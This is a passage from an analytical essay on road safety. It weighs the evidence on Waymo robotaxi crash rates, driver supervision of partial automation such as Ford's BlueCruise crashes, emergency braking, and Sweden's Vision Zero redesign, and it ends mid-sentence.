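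Robotaxis also spend much of their time empty, when a crash can't injure anyone inside them. Abdelhalim (2026), in *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles*, found that Waymo's cars in California had a passenger aboard for only about 54% of 86 million miles. Of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved an empty Waymo. Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, told Zipper that for this sort of reason alone he would expect robotaxis to do a third as much harm to their occupants as ordinary taxis. Empty miles therefore make the injury figures look better, but they can't explain the whole gain, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes with airbag deployments also fell by 82%. The 68% reduction that IIHS found is also a reduction in crashes, not injuries.

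Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, argues that safety claims mean little without details of the "human babysitting" behind them. Waymo says its remote staff give the car extra information in unusual situations, and an outside auditor found that the programme met industry standards. The crash record covers the cars and these staff together, so it is a fair measure of the service but a poorer guide to how the software would do with far fewer staff per car. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymos stopped and blocked junctions, and Cummings thinks the remote operation may have contributed.

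Software updates raise a different problem because a car's safety record may come from slightly different software than it now runs. Koopman wants companies to "reset the odometer" after each major update. The averages are reassuring so far. In the IIHS data, Waymo's crash rate fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, and earlier studies of its cars found similar reductions of 64% and 55%.

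But an average can hide a fault that has not yet hurt anyone. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars were driving past stopped school buses, and said it had fully installed the fix by 17 November. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the fix had worked (Chen, 2026, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*). Most of the reported incidents came after the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its*. Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions, so the fault would not have shown up in the crash rate. A fault in shared software can also affect thousands of cars at once, whereas the usual confidence intervals treat crashes as independent.

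Robotaxis have made errors that few attentive people would make, such as those involving school buses, driving into floodwater, and driving through an active crime scene. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites, according to *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026). The Argument replies that what matters is whether these new errors outnumber the human ones that the cars avoid. For collisions, they clearly don't, because the totals already include any crash they cause. However, *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (Fitzgerald, 2026) points out that the IIHS study covers only collisions. A robotaxi that blocks an ambulance may do serious harm without touching anything. Waymo's comparison also leaves out crashes that its car may have contributed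 to without contact. Nobody seems to have measured how often either happens, for robotaxis or for people.

The last dispute is about which human drivers to compare self-driving cars with. The average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, and Teoh and colleagues say that beating it doesn't by itself make a car "safe". Open Plans, the New York campaign group that published *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?*, wants regulators to compare robotaxis with professional drivers. Its July 2026 report with a Hunter College research programme found that Waymo's rate of serious or fatal crashes was 1.5 times that of New York's for-hire vehicles, Gothamist reported.

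That finding depends on three Waymo crashes in 220 million miles, against 16 for the for-hire fleet in 1.75 billion. City Journal noted in a critique that the confidence intervals overlap. It also argued that the for-hire figure counted only life-threatening or disabling injuries, while the figure for all New York drivers used a much broader definition. For injury crashes in general, where the counts are large, the same report gives rates of 0.71 per million miles for Waymo and 2.15 for New York's for-hire drivers. These figures come from different cities, but they make it unlikely that Waymo looks good only because ordinary drivers are so bad.

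### Why the record can't yet settle the question of deaths

Zipper reported a calculation that made Waymo's cars look deadlier than human drivers. By then the cars had driven about 127 million miles and been in two fatal crashes, or one for every 63.5 million miles. Americans drive about 80 million miles for each road death.

These two figures measure different things. Suppose two cars each drive 100,000 miles and then collide, killing one person. That is one death per 200,000 miles driven, but each car has been in a fatal crash after only 100,000. The Zipper calculation counted deaths per mile for human drivers but involvement in fatal crashes per mile for Waymo. The Argument estimates that human drivers are in a fatal crash about once every 56 million miles, which makes Waymo look slightly better than average. Koopman prefers to divide each death among the vehicles in the crash. By his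 count, Waymo had accumulated 0.47 of a death, while the national average would predict about 1.6 over the same distance.

Neither crash appears to have been Waymo's fault. In one, a speeding driver hit a line of cars stopped at a traffic light, including a Waymo. In the other, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, and then a different vehicle struck him.

Average US drivers would be expected to have about 3.4 deaths over 271.3 million miles (271.3 ÷ 80). Chance has a large effect on numbers this small. A fleet as deadly as the average driver would have two deaths or fewer about a third of the time. A fleet half as deadly would be expected to have 1.7 deaths, but would have three or more about a quarter of the time. A count of two or three could easily come from either fleet.

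The national average is also a poor benchmark for a city taxi, because it includes rural roads and freeways. The IIHS data are a better one. Human drivers on the roads IIHS studied were in 4,895 fatal crashes, or about one per 45 million miles. At that rate, a fleet would be in nearly five fatal crashes over 220 million miles. City Journal counted two for Waymo over that distance. A fleet with the human rate would have two or fewer about one time in seven, so the result is encouraging but inconclusive.

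Koopman told Zipper that a clear comparison would need about 2 billion miles, though he put the figure at a billion in The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*. Waymo accepts that it can't yet draw statistical conclusions about fatal crashes alone. For now, the argument that it prevents deaths rests on how few serious injuries there have been. It is reasonable to bet that fewer serious injuries mean fewer deaths on the streets where its cars already drive, and governments often act on weaker evidence.

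### What if people drive more?

A lower crash rate per mile prevents harm only if extra driving doesn't cancel it out. People drive more when driving becomes cheaper or more pleasant, an effect called induced travel. A passenger in an automated car can work or sleep on the way (*Regulating Robotaxis* (2026) makes part of this point), so a longer commute becomes less of a burden. Robotaxis also add miles by driving around empty.

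Let r be the reduction in crashes per mile and g the growth in miles. If people used to drive M miles at a crash rate of c, they had M × c crashes. They now drive M(1 + g) miles at a rate of c(1 − r). Dividing the new total by the old one gives:

**new crashes ÷ old crashes = (1 − r)(1 + g)**

Total crashes fall only if this is below 1. In Zipper's example, automated cars are 20% safer and driving grows by 30%, so the result is 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04, or 4% more crashes. The break-even growth in driving is r ÷ (1 − r), which rises steeply as the cars get safer:

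| Reduction in crashes per mile | Growth in driving that cancels it |
| --- | --- |
| 20% | 25% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 68% (IIHS) | 213% |
| 82% (Waymo, injury crashes) | 456% |

With the IIHS figure, driving would have to more than triple before crashes increased. Waymo understates its own case when it says that a reduction of more than 80% would be cancelled if driving rose by more than 80%. Driving would have to rise by 400% to cancel an 80% reduction.

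If only some drivers switch, the same test applies to the miles they used to drive, so the result depends on what a robotaxi trip replaces. Someone who switches from their own car to a robotaxi adds empty miles. With a passenger aboard for 54% of the distance, each passenger mile takes about 1.85 miles of driving. Multiplying 1.85 by 0.32 gives 0.59, so crashes would still fall by about 41%.

The growth could be larger if passengers would otherwise have taken the bus or walked. Ride-hailing (services such as Uber and Lyft) offers a rough guide. The transport researcher Bruce Schaller found that serving ride-hail customers took 97% more miles of driving in Chicago, 118% more in San Francisco and 157% more in Boston than the transport they would have used instead, according to Streetsblog USA (2021). With a 68% lower crash rate, even Boston's increase would leave crashes 18% lower. But if the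 true reduction were only the 35% that IIHS measured in San Francisco, that city's increase would produce 42% more crashes. The 35% is probably too low, as explained above, but the result depends heavily on r.

Replacing an Uber with a robotaxi adds much less driving. City Journal says that Waymo's cars are empty 42% of the time and New York's Ubers and Lyfts 33%, so the switch would mean about 15% more driving for the same trips. Yellow taxis are empty 59% of the time, so replacing them would cut driving by nearly a third. Open Plans expects robotaxis to drive more empty miles in Manhattan because parking is scarce, while City Journal expects fewer because customers are closer together.

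The worst case for safety is that robotaxis replace no other cars. In that case, 2,000 robotaxis would add 293,800 miles of driving a day in New York, Streetsblog NYC (2026) reported. At the crash rate IIHS measured, they would add roughly 137 crashes a year, even if they drove better than people.

Waymo cites studies in which shared automated vehicles greatly reduce total driving. Those reductions depend on strangers sharing rides, which they don't seem keen to do. Abdelhalim found an average of 1.4 passengers per trip in California, with no sign of an increase. Private automated cars could have a larger effect on total driving than robotaxis because they would make long journeys easier for their owners, but nobody can measure that effect yet.

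Driving seems unlikely to triple, so induced travel is a serious objection mainly if the 68% doesn't hold up. For that figure to apply to a very large fleet, the cars would have to do about as well on fast rural roads and in snow as they do in Phoenix. The drivers they replaced would also have to be about as dangerous as average. The gain would be smaller if robotaxis mostly replaced careful professionals and larger if they took drunk people home. Other companies would have to match Waymo too, and IIHS warns that its results apply only to Waymo.

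Applying the figure to deaths also assumes that fatal crashes fall by at least as much as ordinary ones. They might fall by more, since serious injuries have fallen faster than minor ones so far. But the deadliest crashes often happen at speeds that Waymo's cars have rarely encountered. Liu also suspects that robotaxi passengers are less likely to wear seat belts. Waymo requires seat belts, but in the IIHS data at least one person was unbelted in five of the 33 occupied cars.

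### Better software or better rules?

The measured gain is about twice what IIHS expected in 2020, when Mueller and colleagues estimated that self-driving cars would prevent only about a third of crashes if they otherwise drove like people. The comparison is rough because the 2020 estimate used more serious crashes from across the country and assumed that every vehicle drove itself. Waymo's cars share the road with tired and distracted drivers, which should make a large reduction harder.

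The most likely explanation is that self-driving cars take fewer risks than people, as well as seeing better. Adding the 41% of crashes that involved planning and deciding errors, such as speeding, to the original third raises the maximum reduction to about 74%, so a 68% reduction is possible for a car that does both.

Waymo's cars have sensors that continuously monitor every side, and this capability probably explains much of the drop in rear-end collisions. The cars also avoid risks partly because of how Waymo chooses to operate them. Waymo designs them to keep to the speed limit and decides where they may go, and it kept driverless cars off freeways during the IIHS study. It is also responsible for the whole fleet. When a Cruise robotaxi dragged an injured pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco in 2023, California regulators fined the company for not being fully truthful about it, and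 its owner, General Motors, later closed the business. Few private drivers face that much scrutiny, and it gives a company good reason to program its cars cautiously.

These are forms of institutional redesign, even though a machine is following the rules. If most of the gain comes from obeying speed limits, a speed limiter in an ordinary car could achieve some of it much more cheaply. But there may be no cheap substitute for the software if most of the gain comes from perception and reaction.

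The existing evidence fills only two of the four boxes that would separate them:

| Crashes per million miles | Ordinary speeds, routes and liability | Waymo's speeds, routes and liability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human driver | 4.06 | Not measured |
| Waymo's software | Not measured | 1.28 |

A trial could fill the top-right box by putting human drivers in a fleet with speed limiters, on the same streets, under a company that is responsible for every crash. New York's for-hire drivers are the nearest existing group, though they still choose their own speeds. Uber and Lyft drivers there have slightly more injury crashes per mile than other drivers, according to City Journal, so being a licensed professional evidently isn't enough by itself to make driving safer.

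The bottom-left box would be dangerous to test on the road, so it needs to be tested in simulation. Waymo has already reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, replacing one of the human drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. The second result is better evidence of skill, because a car can avoid starting many crashes simply by obeying the law, but it has to react well to avoid a crash that somebody else starts. Researchers could rerun the same crashes with the software travelling at the original driver's speed, and again with a model of an attentive human driving at the legal speed. Waymo already uses such a model in its own testing. Independent researchers should run the simulations too, since the company has an interest in the result.

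Waymo's cars are newer than most, with better brakes and safety features, but that seems to explain little of their safety record. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. Robotaxis may also calm the traffic around them, though Lorinc's evidence for this is anecdotal. A car that keeps to the speed limit on a narrow street forces the drivers behind it to do the same, and any crashes this prevents would be missing from Waymo's figures. If the effect is real, it comes from keeping to the limit, so a human driver whose car had a speed limiter would produce it too.

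Cruise could provide the most useful comparison, because its robotaxis also operated in San Francisco and a single company was likewise responsible for them. IIHS counted 41 reportable crashes involving driverless Cruise cars and judged that the car was at least possibly the main contributor in 22% of them, compared with 16% for Waymo. Without Cruise's mileage, we can't tell which company crashed more often. If Cruise crashed much more often per mile on similar streets and at similar speeds, Waymo's software would deserve more of the credit. IIHS wants the federal government to make every company report its driverless miles by month and location, which would allow this comparison for companies still operating.

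## What happens when a machine does only part of the task?

Nobody can buy a driverless car yet. The technology in private cars does only part of the driving, in two very different ways. Partial automation makes the driver a supervisor, while a narrow tool such as automatic emergency braking leaves the driver in charge. Many new cars have both. Strong evidence shows that emergency braking roughly halves the rate at which cars run into the vehicle in front. Researchers have looked for a further gain from partial automation but have not found convincing evidence of one.

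### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the classic explanation of why supervising a machine is so hard, drawing on industrial control rooms and flight decks. Bainbridge argued that designers who see the operator as unreliable automate everything they can and leave the operator the tasks they can't work out how to automate. These are usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails, and both can be harder than the original job.

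Taking over is hard partly because skills fade without practice. An experienced operator who has spent a long time watching an automatic process may handle the controls like a beginner. Operators also tend to take over when something has already gone wrong and the situation calls for more skill than usual. They need an up-to-date picture of what is happening, which takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A driver whose car has failed to notice a stopped vehicle has only a few seconds to understand the situation and respond.

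Watching is hard because attention declines when nothing happens. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies of vigilance in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when there was very little to see. She concluded that an automatic alarm has to do the watching, which raises the question of who will notice if the alarm breaks. Having operators keep a written log of the readings doesn't work well, because they can write down the numbers without taking them in. Making the machine fail more often would give them something to look for, but they would stop trusting it.

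Engineers used to divide work between people and machines using lists of what each does better. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, argued that designers can't use such lists to decide how to automate, because automation changes the work that people still do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. The lists assume that a machine can replace a person in one part of a job without changing the rest, which critics call the "substitution myth". A driver who hands over the steering and pedals to a machine has to supervise it, a new job that few drivers have trained for.

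Redesign can backfire in similar ways. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) takes Bainbridge's idea that a solution can make the problem worse and extends it to training, procedures and design.

### Two crashes with BlueCruise

Ford's partial automation system, BlueCruise, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved stretches of highway. They must keep watching the road, and a camera on the steering column tracks their eyes. In early 2024, about a week apart, two Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at over 70 mph, killing three people. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary* (2026) reconstructs both crashes in unusual detail because the cars had recorded where their drivers were looking.

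A Honda had stopped at night in the centre lane of an interstate in San Antonio, Texas. The car ahead of a Ford changed lanes in time to avoid it. The Ford's driver spent most of the last five seconds before the crash looking at the central screen, which showed directions to a charging station. The distances here assume his recorded speed of 74.7 mph.

| Where the driver was looking | Time | Distance travelled |
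| --- | --- | --- |
| Screen | 1.4 seconds | 153 feet |
| Road | 0.4 seconds | 44 feet |
| Screen | 1.6 seconds | 175 feet |
| Road | 0.4 seconds | 44 feet |
| Screen | 1.0 second | 110 feet |
| Road | 0.2 seconds | 22 feet |

Throughout those five seconds, the monitoring system classified him as attentive, with medium to high confidence. It was designed to alert the driver only after five continuous seconds of looking away, and each brief glance at the road restarted the count. He had triggered two alerts earlier, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. The NTSB calculated that he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. He later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention.

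The Philadelphia driver was going 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit, at 3:16 a.m., after drinking. She hit a car whose driver had stopped to help another motorist, killing that driver and the motorist. Two seconds before the impact, the camera recorded her sitting upright with her eyes open and facing forward. She was holding a rectangular object, probably her phone, at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put a test driver in the same position in the same model of car. Whenever he looked at a phone there, the system recorded him as looking through the windscreen, because the camera could not see the phone.

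Stricter standards for driver monitoring could fix some of this. To earn a top rating from Euro NCAP, the European safety programme for new cars, a car must warn a driver who has looked away for a total of 10 seconds out of 30, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. It must also detect a phone held at the top of the wheel. The San Antonio driver's total was well above the limit, though a single two-second look at the road partway through would have reset the count. The EU has required distraction warnings in all new vehicles since July 2026. The United States has no performance standard for driver monitoring, and the NTSB wants NHTSA to require systems that keep drivers engaged. A better monitor would still be a machine watching a person who is watching another machine, which is close to what Bainbridge meant when she wrote that operators may need "alarms on alarms".

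The NTSB blamed both crashes partly on overreliance on the automation. Two crashes can't show whether BlueCruise makes collisions more common, though, since people also drink, speed and look at screens in ordinary cars. Broader evidence comes from several studies of real driving that the NTSB reviewed, which found that drivers using partial automation take their eyes off the road for longer and do more things unrelated to driving.

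The crashes also weaken the case for narrow tools, because both cars had automatic emergency braking and it did nothing. The NTSB thought these systems probably could not handle approaching a stationary vehicle at highway speed at night. Ford also let drivers switch off the emergency brake while using BlueCruise and set the car's speed assistance to allow up to 20 mph over the limit. The NTSB found that at 45 mph, the Philadelphia car would have been more likely to warn its driver sooner or reduce the force of the crash. A modest speed control might therefore have helped that driver more than better steering.

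### One pilot at the controls

Airliners had capable autopilots long before cars did. Manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise on long flights while the other sleeps, so that airlines would need fewer pilots. The EU's aviation regulator, EASA, commissioned research on whether this could be as safe as having two pilots at work.

The second pilot does a good deal that the autopilot doesn't replace. In *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Zon and Roelen (2025) compared how events in flight might be handled with one pilot at the controls and with two. Each pilot checks the other's decisions, and current technology can do this only for some predictable tasks. In one simulator session, a pilot flying alone made a mistake in choosing a diversion airport and corrected it only after the other pilot returned and they worked through the decision together.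 Pilots also notice when a colleague falls ill, after about 90 seconds on average in one simulation. They may see sweating, a change of skin colour or an odd action, and they can ask a question to make sure. The sensors that Zon and Roelen examined were less accurate than pilots.

Waking the other pilot is a poor substitute for having a second pilot already awake, because people can stay groggy for up to 35 minutes after sleep, and a pilot in that state shouldn't be making decisions. The pilot flying alone may also need the toilet, since the planned solo periods would last 120 to 150 minutes and healthy pilots need to go a little more than every two hours on average.

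Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 "Duration of sleep inertia"*, tested five crews in an Airbus A320 simulator, with one pilot flying alone while the other slept. The pilots flying alone reported more fatigue and boredom, and less workload, than before or after the solo period. We would expect this from Bainbridge's argument, but the experiment had only ten pilots, and they had arrived at 3 a.m. For three of the crews, the researchers closed the destination airport during the solo period and started an engine fire three minutes later. These crews dealt with the fire as quickly as the two crews whose second pilot had been awake for some time. In one of the three, however, the pilot who had just woken judged himself unfit to act, and his colleague had to do everything.

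EASA concluded that, with current cockpits, an equivalent level of safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". That is weaker than a finding that solo flying is dangerous, but it is enough for a regulator to refuse permission. EASA now plans to concentrate on better cockpit technology for crews of two, and will reconsider smaller crews only if data from normal flights show that the technology makes those flights safer. The new systems would therefore have to work first as narrow tools that support two pilots.

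Office workers who supervise AI report a similar strain. Hendrick's *AI Brain Fry, Workslop and the Ironies of Automation* describes a Boston Consulting Group survey of nearly 1,500 workers, published in March 2026. Those who had to monitor AI agents closely reported 14% more mental effort and 12% more mental fatigue than those whose work with AI was less demanding. Workers who used AI to get rid of repetitive tasks reported less burnout. The survey doesn't prove that supervision caused the fatigue, because the results are self-reported and workers with harder jobs may also have to watch AI most closely. But it does suggest that automation meant to relieve tired staff can tire them in a different way.

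### The 2024 study of Nissans and BMWs

The best evidence on partial automation in ordinary cars comes from *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024), a study for IIHS. Cicchino compared cars of the same models with different equipment, using Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMWs and Minis from 2013 to 2017. The manufacturers listed each car's features, and she matched these lists to police crash reports from 17 states and to mileage estimates based on odometer readings. She then adjusted for the state, the model year and the driver's age and sex.

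She counted only crashes the technology might plausibly prevent, those in which a car ran into the vehicle in front or drifted out of its lane. Her main analysis covered only freeways and similar roads, where partial automation is meant to work. The results for rear-end crashes in the Nissans at first seem to favour as much automation as possible.

| Equipment | Rear-end crash rate, compared with Rogues that had none of it |
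| --- | --- |
| Collision warning and emergency braking | 49% lower |
| The same, plus cruise control that keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead | 54% lower |
| The same, plus steering that keeps the car in its lane (partial automation) | 62% lower |

Cars with partial automation had a rear-end crash rate 26% lower than cars with emergency braking alone. To check whether partial automation caused the difference, Cicchino looked at roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers rarely use it and where its steering works only behind another vehicle. If it were the cause, the gap should have shrunk or vanished on these roads, but it grew to 43%. For crashes in which the car left its lane, the gap between cars with partial automation and cars with only lane departure prevention was also larger on slow roads, at 31% compared with 25% on freeways.

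Something else about these cars or their owners was probably responsible, possibly the headlights. IIHS (2024) explains that Rogues of that age had headlights it rated "poor" unless the buyer paid for a better package, and that Rogues with partial automation were more likely to have the better headlights. The gap in lane departure crashes was also widest in the dark. In the BMWs, partial automation made no significant difference to lane departure crashes. Cicchino could not test rear-end crashes in the BMWs because the cars with partial automation also had a better emergency brake.

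The study could have missed a real benefit. Cicchino knew how far the cars had travelled, but not on which roads. If owners of partial automation do more of their driving on freeways, their freeway crash rate will look too high and their rate on slow roads too low, which could produce the same odd pattern even if the system worked. She also didn't know whether drivers had switched the system on, and these were early versions. The result is best read as a failure to find a benefit where one should have been visible, not as proof that there is none. A separate study of General Motors cars, which she cites, also found no meaningful difference in crash risk.

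The 49% for emergency braking is much more secure, because it agrees with estimates of 49% to 50% from studies covering many manufacturers.

### Brakes, warnings and speed limits since then

Emergency braking has spread quickly in the United States, mostly through a voluntary agreement. Twenty carmakers promised to make it standard, and in December 2026 IIHS announced that they had met the final target of equipping at least 95% of their vehicles weighing up to 10,000 pounds. In *Advanced driver assistance*, Mueller's review of recent evidence, insurance data from 2025 link better-rated systems to larger reductions in claims. Another 2025 study checked more than 2,000 vehicles at dealerships and found emergency braking switched on in 93% of them. By contrast, Cicchino reports that owners had never used partial automation in 28% of the General Motors cars that had it.

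Mueller notes that lorries show a similar reduction in rear-end crashes, which matters for cases like Terrell. That crash happened in clear daylight, so a brake would have had a better chance than in the two BlueCruise crashes, although the lorry was going fast and the traffic may have been stationary. Newer systems should cope better with such conditions. A US rule adopted in 2024 will require new cars and other vehicles weighing up to 10,000 pounds to brake automatically for a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 90 mph. The systems must also work in the dark. The deadline is September 2029, but NHTSA now wants to move it to 2031. Nearly all new cars already have an automatic brake, so a delay would mainly affect how well it works in the most dangerous crashes.

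A system that only warns drivers of a collision reduces rear-end crashes by 27%, while one that also brakes automatically halves them, according to a 2017 IIHS study that Mueller cites. Mueller points out that many drivers who drift out of their lane are asleep or incapacitated, which makes it hard for them to respond. A drowsiness warning might help a sleepy driver who still has time to pull over, but it doesn't stop the car if he keeps driving. His employer may also have given him a reason to keep driving, and a warning can't remove that reason.

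Speed assistance reads the speed limit and warns the driver or holds the car back. It can work long before anyone makes a mistake. A slower car gives its driver more time to notice a hazard and leaves the emergency brake with less speed to remove. But the effect depends on the settings. A system that lets the driver choose a margin of 20 mph over the limit does little to slow someone who is determined to speed, as the Philadelphia crash showed.

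### Britain's estimate of costs and benefits

In *Cost and benefit analysis of new vehicle safety technologies*, Seidl, Smith and colleagues (2026) estimated the effect of requiring up to 19 safety technologies in new cars, vans, lorries, buses and coaches in Britain. Across the seven packages they compared, each pound spent on fitting and maintaining the equipment would bring benefits worth £4.30 to £5.70. Over 15 years, the packages would prevent about 5,000 to 14,000 deaths and serious injuries.

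These are forecasts that rest on several assumptions. The benefits include effects on safety, traffic and the environment, all converted into money. Costs fall when manufacturers fit several technologies together, because the technologies can share a camera or radar. A single technology might therefore be worse value on its own.

For a funder, the most important assumption is what would happen without the law. The EU already requires these technologies, so manufacturers would put many of them into British cars anyway. Seidl and colleagues therefore count only the extra vehicles that a law would reach, which gives the marginal effect of the law rather than the larger total effect of the technology. The ratio of benefits to costs could stay high even if the law reached very few extra vehicles, because both would shrink together. Anyone using the study to choose between projects therefore needs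 the number of casualties prevented as well as the ratio.

That number is small relative to the problem. More than 1,600 people died on British roads in 2024 and 28,000 were seriously injured, according to the Department for Transport's *Mandating vehicle safety technologies in GB type approval* (2026). Spread evenly over 15 years, the study's estimates come to 330 to 930 casualties prevented a year, or about 1% to 3% of the 2024 total. The actual effect would start smaller and grow as new vehicles replaced old ones.

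It will also start late. The study's 15 years began in 2025, but the government did not announce its decision to go ahead until 16 July 2026, according to Brake's *All new vehicles in Britain to be fitted with life-saving technology*. Road Safety GB's *Government confirms plan to mandate new vehicle safety technologies* reports that the requirement will apply to new vehicle types that need British approval, and that it includes emergency braking, speed assistance, and warnings for drowsiness and distraction. The requirement is both institutional redesign and narrow technology, since a legal duty puts the tools into cars whose makers or buyers would not have chosen them.

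### Why a more capable machine may be no safer

People often assume that safety improves steadily as a machine takes on more of the work. When somebody has to supervise the machine, it may not, because the supervisor changes too. Let f be the number of times per million miles that the machine makes a mistake that would cause a crash unless a person stepped in. Let m be the share of those mistakes that the person misses. Then:

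**crashes per million miles = f × m**

A better machine has a lower f. But people watch a reliable machine less closely, so m may rise. Here are three invented systems:

| System | Dangerous mistakes per million miles (f) | Share the person misses (m) | Crashes per million miles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clumsy machine, alert supervisor | 100 | 1% | 1 |
| Good machine, bored supervisor | 10 | 20% | 2 |
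| Excellent machine, no supervisor | 0.5 | 100% | 0.5 |

The good machine makes a tenth as many mistakes as the clumsy one but has twice as many crashes, because the people watching it miss a larger share of its mistakes. A tenfold improvement makes the roads safer only if that share rises less than tenfold. Once nobody is watching, every mistake is missed, so the share can't rise any further and each improvement reduces crashes in proportion.

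Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, compares automation to a tree, which falls harder the taller it is. More automation tends to help more while it works and do more damage when it fails, though this may not hold everywhere. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study people operating complex systems, accept that the standard models of levels of automation may not describe how operators behave, and that the models' predictions often don't match what researchers observe.

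So far the evidence looks more like a plateau, where the extra capability brings little or no extra safety, than like the dip in the invented table. Cicchino did not find that cars with partial automation crashed more than cars with emergency braking alone. A study she cites even found that drivers of General Motors cars braked hard less often when using partial automation than when driving by hand in similar conditions.

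Partial automation can prevent few crashes partly because people use it on interstates, which carried 26% of US driving in 2021 but had only 10% of the crashes. Cicchino calculates that just 6% of all police-reported crashes were rear-end or lane departure crashes on interstates. If drivers used partial automation for half of their interstate miles, even a perfect system could prevent only about 3% of crashes, and emergency braking would already have prevented some of those. Emergency braking is cruder than automated steering, but it can easily do more good because it works on every road, not just the safest ones.

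### Does this argue for full automation?

If people are bad at supervising machines, that can also be a reason to build machines that don't need supervision. Bainbridge partly agreed. She wrote that failures that unfold within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, and that nobody should build the plant if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. Waymo's low crash rate is good evidence that removing the supervising driver can work.

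This is a sound argument against stopping halfway. A carmaker that improves partial automation year by year may spend a long time in the middle row of the table, where the car drives well enough that its driver gets bored but still needs that driver. Level 3 cars still have some of this problem, because a driver who has stopped watching the road may have to take over with little idea of what is happening. If a developer can make a car fully driverless within a limited area, doing so is probably safer than selling one that drives itself nearly everywhere under supervision.

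But the argument doesn't count against narrow tools, because they don't require the driver to supervise. With automatic emergency braking, the person does the varied, continuous work that keeps people alert, and the machine watches for the rare event, a task that people get bored doing. In 1983, Bainbridge wanted machines to do this part of the job. A driver may still rely too much on the automatic brake, but he is at least already driving if it fails.

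Full automation also moves some human work elsewhere. Waymo's remote staff, for example, join each unusual situation partway through, as did the operators Bainbridge described. This matters less if the car can stop safely and wait for an answer. An airliner can't, which is one reason the advice to automate fully is little help to EASA at present.

Carmakers can also improve partial automation without removing the driver. Mueller reports that some let drivers make small steering corrections without switching the system off, so that drivers stay involved. The NTSB wants Ford to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use, and to limit how far the car can exceed the speed limit. Changes like these make partial automation less convenient, which may be why not all carmakers have made them.

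Narrow tools have the advantage for now because new vehicle technology spreads slowly. Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, first appeared in US cars in 1995 and became standard on all new models only in 2017. Mueller expects it to take until the 2030s to reach 95% of the cars on the road, and expects it to be decades before most vehicles drive themselves. In the meantime, most drivers who fall asleep at the wheel will be in cars and lorries that still need a human driver.

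## What does redesigning the road system achieve?

Road crashes killed 19 of every million people in Sweden in 2025, though Swedes get as tired and distracted as anyone else. Daily Baltic's *Estonia had Europe’s sixth-lowest road death rate in 2025* (2026) gives the same rate for Norway and 43 per million for Europe as a whole. The US rate was about 115 per million in 2024. Part of the gap exists because Americans drive much more, but Sweden has also spent nearly thirty years rebuilding its roads on the assumption that drivers will make mistakes. Several measures used in Sweden and other countries cut serious injuries by a third or more where they are built. Many American cities have adopted Sweden's goal but have built very little to meet it.

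### Sweden's Vision Zero

Vision Zero, which the Swedish parliament adopted in 1997, is the goal that nobody should die or be seriously injured on the roads. Engineers pursue it through the Safe System approach, which is based on the assumptions that people will make mistakes and that the human body can survive only a limited force. Under this approach, the people who design and run the roads share responsibility for crashes with the people who use them.

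Claes Tingvall, one of the policy's architects, and Narelle Haworth described shared responsibility in a 1999 paper. Under this principle, road users must follow the rules, but if they don't, whether through ignorance, unwillingness or inability, and somebody gets hurt, the designers have to change the system again. The Terrell driver would still have gone to prison, but the road authority would also have had to make changes.

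The same paper turned the limits of the body into speeds, assuming a well-designed car and fastened seat belts:

| Possible collision | Highest acceptable speed |
| --- | --- |
| A car hits a pedestrian | 30 km/h (19 mph) |
| Two cars collide side-on at a junction | 50 km/h (31 mph) |
| Two cars collide head-on | 70 km/h (43 mph) |
| Neither side-on nor head-on collisions are possible | 100 km/h (62 mph) or more |

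The authority can limit traffic to 70 km/h where cars might collide head-on, or it can install a median barrier and allow higher speeds. Vision Zero therefore restricts speed less than its reputation suggests.

Swedish road deaths fell from about 61 per million people in 1997 (541 deaths) to 19 per million today. Progress was slower than planned, with 471 deaths in 2007 against a target of 270. Other European countries also became much safer over this period, partly because cars improved. The national trend therefore can't show how much the policy contributed, and studies of single measures are better evidence.

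### Why a small cut in speed saves many lives

A driver doing 30 km/h who takes one second to react and then brakes hard will stop in about 13 metres. At 50 km/h, the car covers nearly 14 metres before the driver touches the brake, so it would hit a child 13 metres ahead at full speed. Slower collisions are also less violent, because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed. A 10% cut in speed removes 19% of the energy. A pedestrian's risk of dying halves when the impact speed drops from 40 to 30 km/h, according to The Week's *Helsinki's year of zero road fatalities*.

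The Swedish researcher Göran Nilsson combined these effects in what is now called the power model. He based it on crash counts from before and after Sweden changed its speed limits:

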